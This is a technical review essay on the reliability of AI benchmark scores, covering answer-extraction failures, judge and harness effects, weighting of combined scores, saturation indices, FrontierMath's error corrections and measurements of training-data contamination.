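ProteinLMBench, one of the toolkit's knowledge benchmarks, has 944 questions with six options each. Random guessing would get about 157 right, or 16.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.11%, which is one question. Four other models also scored below the guessing rate, including Claude Opus 4.1 at 11.65%. Scores this low probably mean that replies were missing or cut short, or that the software could not read them. The 0.11% result alone lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge score from 71.2 to 59.3.

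DeepSeek R1's score of zero on SciCode may be a similar case. SciEvalKit stores replies in spreadsheet cells by default, and according to its manual, R1's replies on SciCode can be too long to fit in one.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured how the limit on answer length and the rule for extracting answers affected the score of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,319 school mathematics problems. With a limit of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, the model scored 51.55%, because the limit cut off 59% of its answers. With 1,024 tokens it scored 93.18%. Verma also scored one fixed set of answers with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.37%, taking the number after a required marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

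Faulty extraction hurts some models more than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that standard rules failed to find an answer in 3.6% of Gemma-3 27B's replies to GPQA questions, 21.2% of Apertus 70B's and 32.4% of Llama-3 3B's. On an easier set of science questions, the same rules failed on 5.2% of the Llama model's replies and almost none of the others'. A GPQA ranking based on these rules would partly measure how tidily each model writes its answers.

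The wording of the prompt seems to matter less than it used to, at least for multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI compared four common code libraries for GPQA Diamond and found that they use different instructions and temperatures. EleutherAI's general toolkit, lm-evaluation-harness, includes an instruction to think step by step and by default sets the temperature to zero for models hosted by companies. OpenAI's code for its open model gpt-oss has no such instruction and uses a temperature of one. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance because the benchmark has only 198 questions. An earlier mismatch that Epoch AI attributed to settings was larger. A 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55%, compared with a published 65%.

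Prompts can still matter when a benchmark expects an unusual answer format. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) re-ran 14 benchmarks from HELM, an older suite, without the worked examples in HELM's prompts and at a higher temperature. On six of the benchmarks, the new scores typically differed from HELM's by about 7 points. On four others, they typically differed by about 25 points, and the paper excluded those four from its main analysis. Only three models appear in both sets of results, so this is a rough check.

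For open models, which many companies host, Epoch AI found that the choice of host affected scores most. Some hosts returned empty or shortened answers. One host did not receive the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

Studies of model judges similarly suggest that the choice of judge usually matters more than its instructions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models as judges with several prompts and rating scales. On average, the judges correctly decided whether an answer was accurate 96.5% of the time, and the choice of judge was the largest source of variation. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had models grade solutions to research-level mathematics from 1 to 10. OpenAI's open models used the whole scale, while Qwen models gave most solutions close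 to 10. Changing the prompt barely altered the rankings from OpenAI's models.

A lenient judge is a problem even if it treats every model alike, because marks near the top of the scale leave little room to separate good solutions from bad ones. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) compared four judges on scientific questions and found that they agreed on large gaps between systems but not on near-ties. One judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched a human rater's choice in 77% of blind comparisons. A leaderboard that relies on one judge can probably separate strong systems from weak ones, but it shouldn't be used to decide first place when the top systems are a point apart.

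The effects are largest for agents, because their scores also depend on the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, with a standard set-up and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The paper adds that researchers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances in models.

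### Controlling tools and costs

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to deal with this problem for research agents. The suite, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 11 benchmarks covering literature search, coding, data analysis and complete small projects. The team built it on Inspect because Inspect works with many models and keeps useful logs. Epoch AI uses Inspect's log viewer to publish the prompt, response and score for every question. A few minutes reading such a log would probably show whether the model or the scoring had failed in a case like Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on ProteinLMBench.

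Inspect leaves many decisions to the tester. It records how many tokens a model used but not what they cost, and it had no tools for combining benchmarks into a suite with a leaderboard. Bragg and colleagues added both, along with a standard set of research tools. Their literature search can exclude papers published after a given date, such as 1 June 2025 for the paper-finding tasks. An agent tested in 2027 can then search the same papers as one tested in 2025, without finding the answers in newer ones.

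The leaderboard compares costs in dollars, converted from token counts using a frozen price list. Every agent's cost is recalculated when the list is updated, so a price cut by one company doesn't make newer entries look more efficient. The leaderboard also labels each agent by how open its code and model are, and by whether it used the standard tools, its own interface to them or entirely different ones.

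The institute's own agent, Asta v0, came first with 53.0%. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, scored 44.0% with GPT-5 and 32% with the smaller GPT-5-mini, which cost only $0.04 per problem. Two of the cheaper models cost 3 to 25 times less per token than stronger models, but ReAct cost twice as much to run with them because they took more steps or got stuck in loops.

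Providing standard tools doesn't guarantee that agents are compared under the same conditions. Asta v0 is labelled "fully custom", while ReAct used the standard tools, so the nine-point gap between them reflects different tools as well as a different design. Bragg and colleagues attribute the gap to tools made specifically for science, which seems likely, and readers can at least see from the label that the tools differed.

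AstaBench also covers a very different mix of subjects. Six of its 11 benchmarks are about computer science alone, and they hold nearly three quarters of the test problems. Two are about biology, three are mixed, and none is specifically about physics or chemistry. SciEvalKit's grid has no column for computer science. Both projects describe their coverage as broad, but they differ enough that a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

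### Three averages, three leaders

SciEvalKit's overall text score is the average of four capability scores, each of which is the average of its benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored (66.06 + 29.57 + 45.19 + 61.51)/4 = 50.58 for knowledge, code, symbolic reasoning and hypothesis generation. The only hypothesis generation benchmark therefore has a weight of one quarter in the overall score, while each of the six knowledge benchmarks on the leaderboard has a weight of one twenty-fourth.

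Other weights are just as defensible, and they change the order:

| Way of averaging | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four capabilities equally, as published | 50.58 | 47.57 | 47.21 |
| The same without hypothesis generation | 46.94 | 49.38 | 47.72 |
| All 11 text benchmarks equally | 55.22 | 53.73 | 57.11 |

All three rows use the same published results, but each has a different leader. The second and third leads each depend heavily on one benchmark. When hypothesis generation is left out, Qwen3-Max comes first because it scored 75.64 on AstroVisBench, where the next best model scored 48.12. On SciCode, the other coding benchmark, it scored below both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. GPT-5's lead in the last row depends on ProteinLMBench, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 21%, not far above guessing. Without that benchmark, Gemini leads again, by 58.6 to 56.9.

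The paper's commentary on these results is unreliable because it sometimes contradicts the tables. The paper defines seven capabilities but in places refers to five, and one list of five merges the three image capabilities into "diagram understanding". It also says that Gemini 3 Pro ranks first in four of five dimensions, but in the table of text results Gemini leads only in hypothesis generation and the overall average. Across all seven capabilities, it leads in three.

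Elsewhere the paper says that models differ most in image reasoning, and then that they differ least. The scores support the second statement, since they span about 17 points for image reasoning and 48 for perception. The paper also says that general-purpose models still beat those tuned for science, but its tables include no science-tuned models.

There are still good reasons to publish a combined score. Someone choosing a model for a whole university can't study 14 columns, and a single number makes new models easy to compare with old ones. Averaging also reduces the effect of chance and of faults in individual benchmarks, provided no single benchmark has too much weight. The practice is well established. Ni and colleagues describe how GLUE, released in 2018, put nine tests of English under one framework because systems that did well on one narrow task often failed on others.

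The weights in a combined score express a judgement about what matters in science, usually without anyone defending it. Giving hypothesis generation a quarter of the total treats it as equal in importance to all of scientific knowledge. That may be right for research, but one benchmark and a small judge model are not enough to measure a capability that important. A combined score also doesn't show which areas are untested, so a model could be very bad at reading chemical diagrams without losing a point.

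The SciEvalKit paper states a preference for analysing capabilities separately, although its tables include an overall score. The project has since combined eight benchmarks into a single score from 0 to 100, the "SGI-Index", which is reported on *SGI-Probe*, InternScience's web page for the toolkit. The index leaves out MaScQA, the toolkit's only benchmark devoted to materials science, so that subject now counts only through multidisciplinary benchmarks.

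The index does not count missing results as zero, which is fair to models that nobody has fully tested. But if it averages only the results a model has, a model can rank higher because a low score is missing. On the December 2025 scores, this method would give Gemini 3 Pro 54.1 and GPT-5 50.2. If GPT-5's low SciCode score were missing, GPT-5 would rise to 55.4 and take the lead.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes an index that uses a statistical model fitted to 59 benchmarks instead of hand-picked weights, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks. The simplest safeguard is to publish every component score, as SciEvalKit does, so that readers can apply their own weights or ignore the average. A materials laboratory, for example, might look first at MaScQA, see that OpenAI's o3 scored 93.85%, GPT-5 93.54% and Gemini 3 Pro 91.23%, and conclude that it needs a harder test.

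## Saturation: when top models can no longer be told apart

Close scores at the top of a table, like those on MaScQA, can mean that the best models have mastered the subject, or that the test is too small or too flawed to separate them. Akhtar and colleagues measured how common such ties are across 60 text-only benchmarks, using an index that runs from 0 to 1. A value near 1 means that chance could easily explain the gap between the best model and the fifth-best.

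### How the index works

Let s₁ be the best score on a benchmark, s₅ the fifth-best and n the number of items. The first step is to estimate the standard error of the gap between the two scores:

SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}.

Dividing the gap by this error gives R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and the index is

exp(−R²).

If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an index of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

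The saturation rating depends on a modelling choice, because this formula divides by the square root of the number of items (√n) instead of the usual n. A test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, therefore counts as if it had 14. Suppose the best model scores 94% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 91%. The standard error is then 9.9 points, R is 0.30 and the index is 0.91, which counts as very high. If the formula used n, the same scores would give a standard error of 2.6 points, an R of 1.14 and an index of 0.28, which counts as low.

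The team chose the square root because its benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the ordinary formula would give the largest ones tiny standard errors and an index close to zero. The choice has some merit because adding questions doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from prompts, settings and wrong answer keys. But there is no particular reason to use the square root, and it is a severe correction, since halving the standard error takes 16 times as many questions instead of four times as many.

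The team's own worked cases show how much depends on it. The last column here applies the ordinary formula to the same gaps:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with the full sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
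| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

On HLE, the ordinary standard error of the gap between two models' scores is about 1.3 points, so an 11-point lead is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Under the published method, the standard error is 9.3 points, and the same lead would not be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

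The ordinary formula has its own problem near 100%, where the standard error becomes very small. The top five models on MATH-500 scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of five questions. The full-sample index is only 0.14, although most people would call the test saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their results depended on these settings. Using the full sample size barely changed the ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated (the rank correlation was 0.92). But they also sort the benchmarks into five bands, and only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) stayed in the same band. When they used the third-best model instead of the fifth-best, 48.3% did. The index therefore seems fairly good for comparing benchmarks, but much less good for counting how many are saturated.

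### Ties far below the ceiling

The index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling. Five models tied at 30% can get the same value as five tied at 99%. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as stagnant, since its top models were tied at about 79%.

SGI-Bench looks like a clearer case of saturation. In its December 2025 table, the best model scored 33.83 and the fifth-best 31.09, on 1,263 items. If these scores are percentages, the top models earn about a third of full marks, and the standard error is 11.1 points, which gives an R of 0.25 and an index of 0.94. Using the full sample size of 1,263 would lower the index to 0.11.

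The SGI-Score fits this formula only loosely, because the formula assumes that every item counts equally and is either right or wrong, while the SGI-Score weights items unequally and relies partly on model judges. Akhtar and colleagues warn that scores from model judges need their own error estimates. Others have already used the index more freely. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), for example, extends it to seven benchmarks of writing.

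The near-tie on SGI-Bench also comes partly from averaging, since first-place Gemini 3 Pro and fifth-place GPT-5.2 Pro have very different scores on laboratory protocols and research ideas.

### What the 60 benchmarks have in common

At the default settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The team fitted a statistical model to see which benchmark properties went with a high index. Age and the number of test items had the most consistent effects.

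Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers keep improving their models against a fixed target until the differences between models disappear. This is plausible, but older tests are also often easier, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

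The effect of test size is partly built into the index's formula. If the same two models kept their scores of 94% and 91% on a test of 10,000 questions instead of 198, the index would fall from 0.91 to 0.52. The practical advice still holds because larger tests do separate models better.

Several common safeguards against saturation showed no clear benefit. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written tests seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of a similar age, although remaining age differences may also explain part of that difference.

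Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, and they conclude that secrecy alone does not protect a benchmark. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so the study provides almost no evidence on whether secrecy helps. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%.

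The sample also limits what the study shows about science. It leaves out tests with images, even though many scientific tasks require them, and favours benchmarks that developers already report often. Some records also contain errors. For example, the study lists GPQA Diamond at 564 questions instead of 198, though correcting this would only raise the benchmark's index from 0.80 to 0.88.

Public leaderboards may also go out of date just as a benchmark saturates. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores for MMLU or MATH-500. When leading models have no reported scores, the top five on a leaderboard are no longer the five best models. The paper also cautions that a missing score does not prove saturation, since a company may leave one out for reasons of cost or marketing.

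### Finding the cause of a plateau

A plateau at 94% may mean that models have mastered the skill. The most direct check is to test them on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the top models again score about 94%, and their remaining mistakes have no pattern, they have probably nearly mastered the skill. Slightly harder questions would show how far that mastery extends.

Small samples are the easiest cause of a tie to detect, because the calculation requires only the scores and the number of questions. A test needs about 590 questions for a lead of 94% to 91% to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, if the two scores are treated as independent. Comparing the models question by question reduces that to about 300, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between their answers. If a larger test separates the models, the small sample caused the tie.

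When answer keys are wrong, the best models miss the same questions and often agree on an answer that is marked wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who gave 12 models 5,406 MMLU questions and looked at 69 where the models' shared answer conflicted with the key. The key was wrong in 63 cases, and the models' answer was right in 61. Agreement among models is therefore a good way to find suspect questions, but people still have to check them because models also share mistakes.

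A model that scores 94% on GPQA Diamond gets about 12 questions wrong. A few specialists could examine all of them in a week or two, which would reveal more about the gap between that score and 100% than testing another model.

Tuning to the test means improving a model on a benchmark's style of question more than on the skill being tested. Leaked questions have a similar effect. In either case, the model should do noticeably worse on new questions written to the same specification, or on other tests of the same skill. A benchmark can have more than one problem at once. Akhtar and colleagues cite the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found that some tests rejected working solutions and that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had trained on the software projects the tasks came from.

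Having human experts take the test is another way to check why scores have stagnated. If specialists also scored about 33 on SGI-Bench, the scoring rules would be the likely cause, whereas a score of 80 would mean the models share a real weakness.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, went from extremely hard to nearly solved in less than two years. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A computer can check the answers, but a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days.

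Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a starting score of 2.0%, or 24% if OpenAI's o3 is included, and a best score of 40.7% at the end of 2025, close to the median forecast of 40%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls predicting 32% for the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts, but the best score was 94% by September.

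That month GPT-6 Astra also solved the last open problem in Tier 4, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Saturated here means that each problem has been solved by at least one AI, which is a weaker condition than one model solving them all. Akhtar and colleagues use a different definition, which depends on whether the top models are tied.

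Some of the rise from 40.7% to 94% probably came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI had found errors in about 1 in 20 of a random sample of the problems, but in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revised version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), followed on 12 June. It addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems in the full set.

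If a third of the original problems were unusable, no model could have scored much above 67%, and a model that scored 40.7% had solved about 61% of the usable ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. That limit is close to the share of problems without a fatal error, so errors in the answer key may partly explain it.

OpenAI's role also raises the possibility of tuning. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions. OpenAI can see the problems and solutions for all except 50, which Epoch AI holds back. A model that had gained from this access should do worse on those 50. At a score of about 94%, however, only a gap of more than roughly 7 points could be distinguished from chance. AI systems also solved open mathematics problems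 during 2026, for which nobody had an answer key, so real mastery is the more likely explanation for most of the rise.

### Giving up one of four constraints

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) argues that the usual way of making reasoning tests no longer works. Designers wrote text-only tasks that took experts a few hours at most, were easy to grade, and were still done better by human experts than by AI. The article proposes giving up at least one of these four constraints.

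Tests with images take the least work to make. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA product, gave models the instruction manual, and asked at which step each part first appears. The top models scored about 40%, while informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour.

Longer tasks are another option. A model could play many games of a card game such as Magic: The Gathering, since people become good at a game over many rounds. It could also write a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions for a computer) as efficient as the ones people use. Only giving models more text to read may not be enough, since Claude Mythos scored 80% on one such test, where earlier models had scored below 40%.

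For work that is hard to grade, Epoch AI suggests using judges who already assess people. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. Evaluators could likewise submit a model's paper to a conference or its article to a law review. This would be slow, and journals might not welcome it, but it would avoid the need for a new grading scheme.

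The last constraint a benchmark can drop is that human experts are able to do the task. Some unsolved problems have solutions that a computer can check, and optimisation problems usually leave room to improve on the best human result. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

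Those results also show that the saturation index can mislead when scores are near zero. With the top model at 3% and the fifth at 0%, the index is about 0.78, so a test the models had barely begun to solve would count as highly saturated.

Results on recent science benchmarks mostly support Epoch AI's argument. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of TheoPhysEval, which stayed close to the old format, but did much worse on the raw laboratory data in BioBasicsBench and the open-ended decisions in LabBench.

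Giving up a constraint may delay saturation only briefly, though. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 2026, five months after the furniture results, models had become much better at that task. Epoch AI also accepts that the new kinds of test take more time and money to make.

### Losing the upper bound

A low score on a good test is evidence that a model cannot do something. Developers' safety policies rely on this when they use tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Once models score near the ceiling, the test gives only a lower bound on their ability.

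METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had this problem with its software tasks. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human expert, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is so wide because the model had nearly saturated the tasks and few of them were long.

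More long tasks would narrow the interval, but timing two experts on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and models might improve a good deal before it was finished. The problem is worse in science, because an experiment can take months and may not produce an agreed result.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that the comparison between models can continue after any one test has saturated. It relies on the fact that different benchmarks have some models in common. The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

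1 / [1 + exp(−a(C − D))].

This curve is S-shaped, so scores change slowly when a test is far too hard or far too easy for a model, and quickly in between. Suppose an old test and a new one have the same slope. Model A scores 90% on the old test and 30% on the new one, and model B has taken only the new one and scored 60%. The curve then predicts that B would score about 97% on the old test. The 7-point gap on the old test and the 30-point gap on the new one represent the same difference in capability.

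The curve also explains why progress can look sudden. Todd says his forecasts were too low partly because he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, when it represented about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Near the top of the scale, going from 97% to 98% takes about as much added capability as going from 50% to 60%, so a few errors in the answer key can hide a large difference between models.

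In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. On separate versions of the index for mathematics and software, Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, behind Fable 5.1 with 167. A single capability score does not show this difference, much as a single science score does not show differences between sciences. The top of the scale also depends on benchmarks that still separate the best models, so the index needs a steady supply of new ones.

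Converting the scale into practical terms is harder still. Some forecasters use the index to estimate how long a task a model can complete. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Work inside a company is messier than a benchmark task, so the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. The index can still show which of two models is stronger on benchmarks, but a gap this large makes it a poor basis for predicting how much of a research project either could complete alone.

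## Contamination: when models have met the questions before

One reason benchmark scores can overstate how well models do in real work is that the models have already seen the questions. The questions can appear in the training data (training contamination) or turn up in a web search during the test (search-time contamination). Researchers can often show that a leak happened, but it is much harder to show how much it raised the scores.

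### How questions reach a model

Many questions were on the web before anyone put them in a benchmark. MMLU's questions came from free exam preparation pages, so a large sample of web training data probably includes some of them, even if the developer removed every copy of MMLU itself. Other questions reach the web later. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched large collections of web text for benchmark questions and traced the matches to their pages. They found online quizzes and newer benchmarks that reuse older questions, as well as papers and blogs that quote questions as examples, which is how some GPQA questions got onto the open web.

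Deleting exact copies of benchmark questions from the training data still leaves much contamination behind. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) list paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and model-generated text. If a developer trains a model on the output of another model that has memorised a question, the new model can learn that question even if the developer never uses the benchmark directly.

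Contamination can also happen during post-training, when developers use collections of questions with answers to teach a model to follow instructions and solve tasks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) points out that these collections can contain questions much like a benchmark's, and that some people may include test questions on purpose to get a higher score. With live search, an agent can look up a question that someone posted the day before, without any training on it.

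### What a leak adds to a score

Suppose that 20% of a benchmark's questions have leaked, that a model always answers those correctly, and that its true accuracy is 60%. Its score will be

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%.

An uncontaminated model with a true accuracy of 65% would rank below it.

This is the worst case, because a model can train on a question without remembering the answer. Let L be the share of questions that leaked and a the model's true accuracy. Let r be the recall rate, meaning the fraction of leaked questions that the model would have missed but now gets right. The leak then adds

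L × r × (1 − a)

to the score. In the example r is 1, so the gain is 0.2 × 1 × 0.4, or 8 points. If the model remembered only one in ten of the answers it needed, the gain would be less than 1 point.

Strong models gain less because of the last factor. A model with a true accuracy of 95% can gain at most 1 point from the same leak, since it would have answered nearly all the leaked questions correctly anyway. Leaks can therefore add more points on hard tests such as HLE than on nearly saturated ones, although a single point may decide the ranking on the latter.

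### Searching the text that models train on

Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text from two public collections made for training language models (the Pile and DCLM-baseline) and three web crawls from early 2025. They cut each benchmark question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and counted the question as a match if at least 80% of its pieces appeared in a collection. The table shows the share of questions that matched in the Pile, DCLM-baseline and two of the crawls.

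| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | First 2025 crawl | Second 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 10.8% | 15.6% | 14.6% | 30.2% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |

In DCLM-baseline, 83% of the matching questions across all the benchmarks appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, as did 58% in the first 2025 crawl. At most about 3% of the matches were false, usually on very short questions.

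The zeros are less reassuring than they look, because they partly reflect when the benchmarks were released. GPQA came out in November 2023, after both of the older collections end, so it could not have been in them. The first 2025 crawl contains four of its 448 questions, and the second contains nine. HLE came out in January 2025, the month of the first crawl, so copies had little time to spread. Very little can be inferred from these results about models trained in 2026.

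Exact matching also misses paraphrases and sometimes even copies that differ only in capitalization. But a question on the web may never reach a particular model, because developers filter the pages they use. A corpus search can therefore only roughly estimate L, and it cannot estimate r.

Reddy and Karmakar used an ordinary web search instead. They took nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 513 in all, and searched for the opening of each one. They counted a question as exposed if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results along with the correct answer. Overall, 13.8% of the questions were exposed, within the range that Xu and colleagues found. Science, technology and mathematics had the highest rate, 18.1%, compared with about 12% for everything else.

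That gap is close to the limit of what chance could produce, and the figures for single subjects are much weaker evidence. Philosophy's 66.7%, for example, is six questions out of nine. Reddy and Karmakar also estimate that exposure added 5.4 points to science scores. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, multiplying an accuracy of 74% by the exposure rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, so it depends directly on the choice of factor.

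### Changing the wording

A model that has memorised a question instead of understanding the subject may fail when the question is reworded. Reddy and Karmakar tested this with 100 other MMLU questions in six subjects. They had GPT-4o write two new versions of each question, a paraphrase and an indirect version that describes the question's main subject without naming it. They then gave all three versions to six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B.

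Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Llama and Qwen each lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o gained 0.6.

Harder wording could explain such a fall even if the models had memorised none of the questions. For example, a biology question that mentions the mitochondrion might be reworded to refer to the part of the cell that makes most of its ATP, so the model has to identify the mitochondrion before it can start on the original question. If models managed this extra step 89% of the time and failed the question otherwise, accuracy would fall from 61.5% to about 54.5%, the measured result. A rewriter can also make a question ambiguous or change its answer by mistake. GPT-4o may have avoided the fall partly because the rewritten questions were in its own phrasing.

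The results by subject also give only weak support for the link with exposure. Scores on the indirect versions fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each. They fell by 13.5 points in computer science, 8.3 in biology and 5.1 in mathematics, although science had the highest exposure rate in the web search.

Some of the scores look faulty too. DeepSeek R1 got only 29.2% on the original questions, hardly better than guessing, which suggests the software misread its replies or cut them short. The average fall is 7.0 points across models but 11.5 across subjects, and the two figures should be nearly the same.

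Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, rephrased questions about long passages without changing the meaning and found that this can move scores a long way in both directions. On one set, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.83 to 0.50, GPT-4o's stayed at 0.72, and Phi-4's rose from 0.63 to 0.80. Memory of the original wording can't explain a 17-point rise, so a fall of similar size is not good evidence of memory by itself. A fairer test would also reword questions too new for the models to have seen. If accuracy fell by 3 points on the new questions and 10 on the old ones, memory would be a plausible explanation for the 7-point difference.

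In their third test, Reddy and Karmakar hid either a wrong option or one word of the question and asked the model to supply the missing text. This flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised, which is almost certainly too high, because a well-read person can often fill in a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Reproducing a wrong option exactly is better evidence, and five of the six models did this for 13% to 21% of questions. Even then, some options are easy to guess, such as the last in a regular series of numbers.

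Song, Yan and colleagues looked for models that did better on damaged questions. In the control condition, one copy of a model passed the full question to a second copy, which answered it. In the other conditions, several copies each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material, and the last copy answered from the combined versions. Many models sometimes scored higher in these conditions than in the control. The team suggests that the scattered clues helped the models recall the original question. But seeing several versions may also help a model that has never seen the question, for instance if one version is clearer. The test used only 100 questions, so small gains could also be due to chance.

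### Leaking answers on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of a leak most cleanly by choosing which questions to leak. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, half involving database queries and half short Python programs. Each task shows an arbitrary code and four possible values for a missing part of the program. A private list links each code to the right value. Nothing in the task reveals the link, so a model that has not seen the list can only guess and should score 25%.

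Singh then trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model. Adapter A learned the links for half the tasks and adapter B learned the other half, both with many repetitions. For each task, one version of the model had therefore seen the answer and the other had not. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so a difference between them could not come from one set of questions being easier.

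| Model and tasks | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain | Gain after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 |

All four gains are too large to be due to chance, so exposure does raise scores, but by less than one might expect. An unexposed model missed about 75% of the tasks, so the gains amount to between 4% and 14% of the missed tasks. With a recall rate of 14%, the 20% leak in the earlier example would add about 1 point instead of 8.

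This recall rate may not apply to science benchmarks. Singh applied the adapters at 28% to 44% of full strength, and a higher strength might have produced larger gains. The links are also arbitrary, whereas a real question and its answer fit with other things a model knows. That could make the answer easier to remember, but the model would also be more likely to get it right without the leak.

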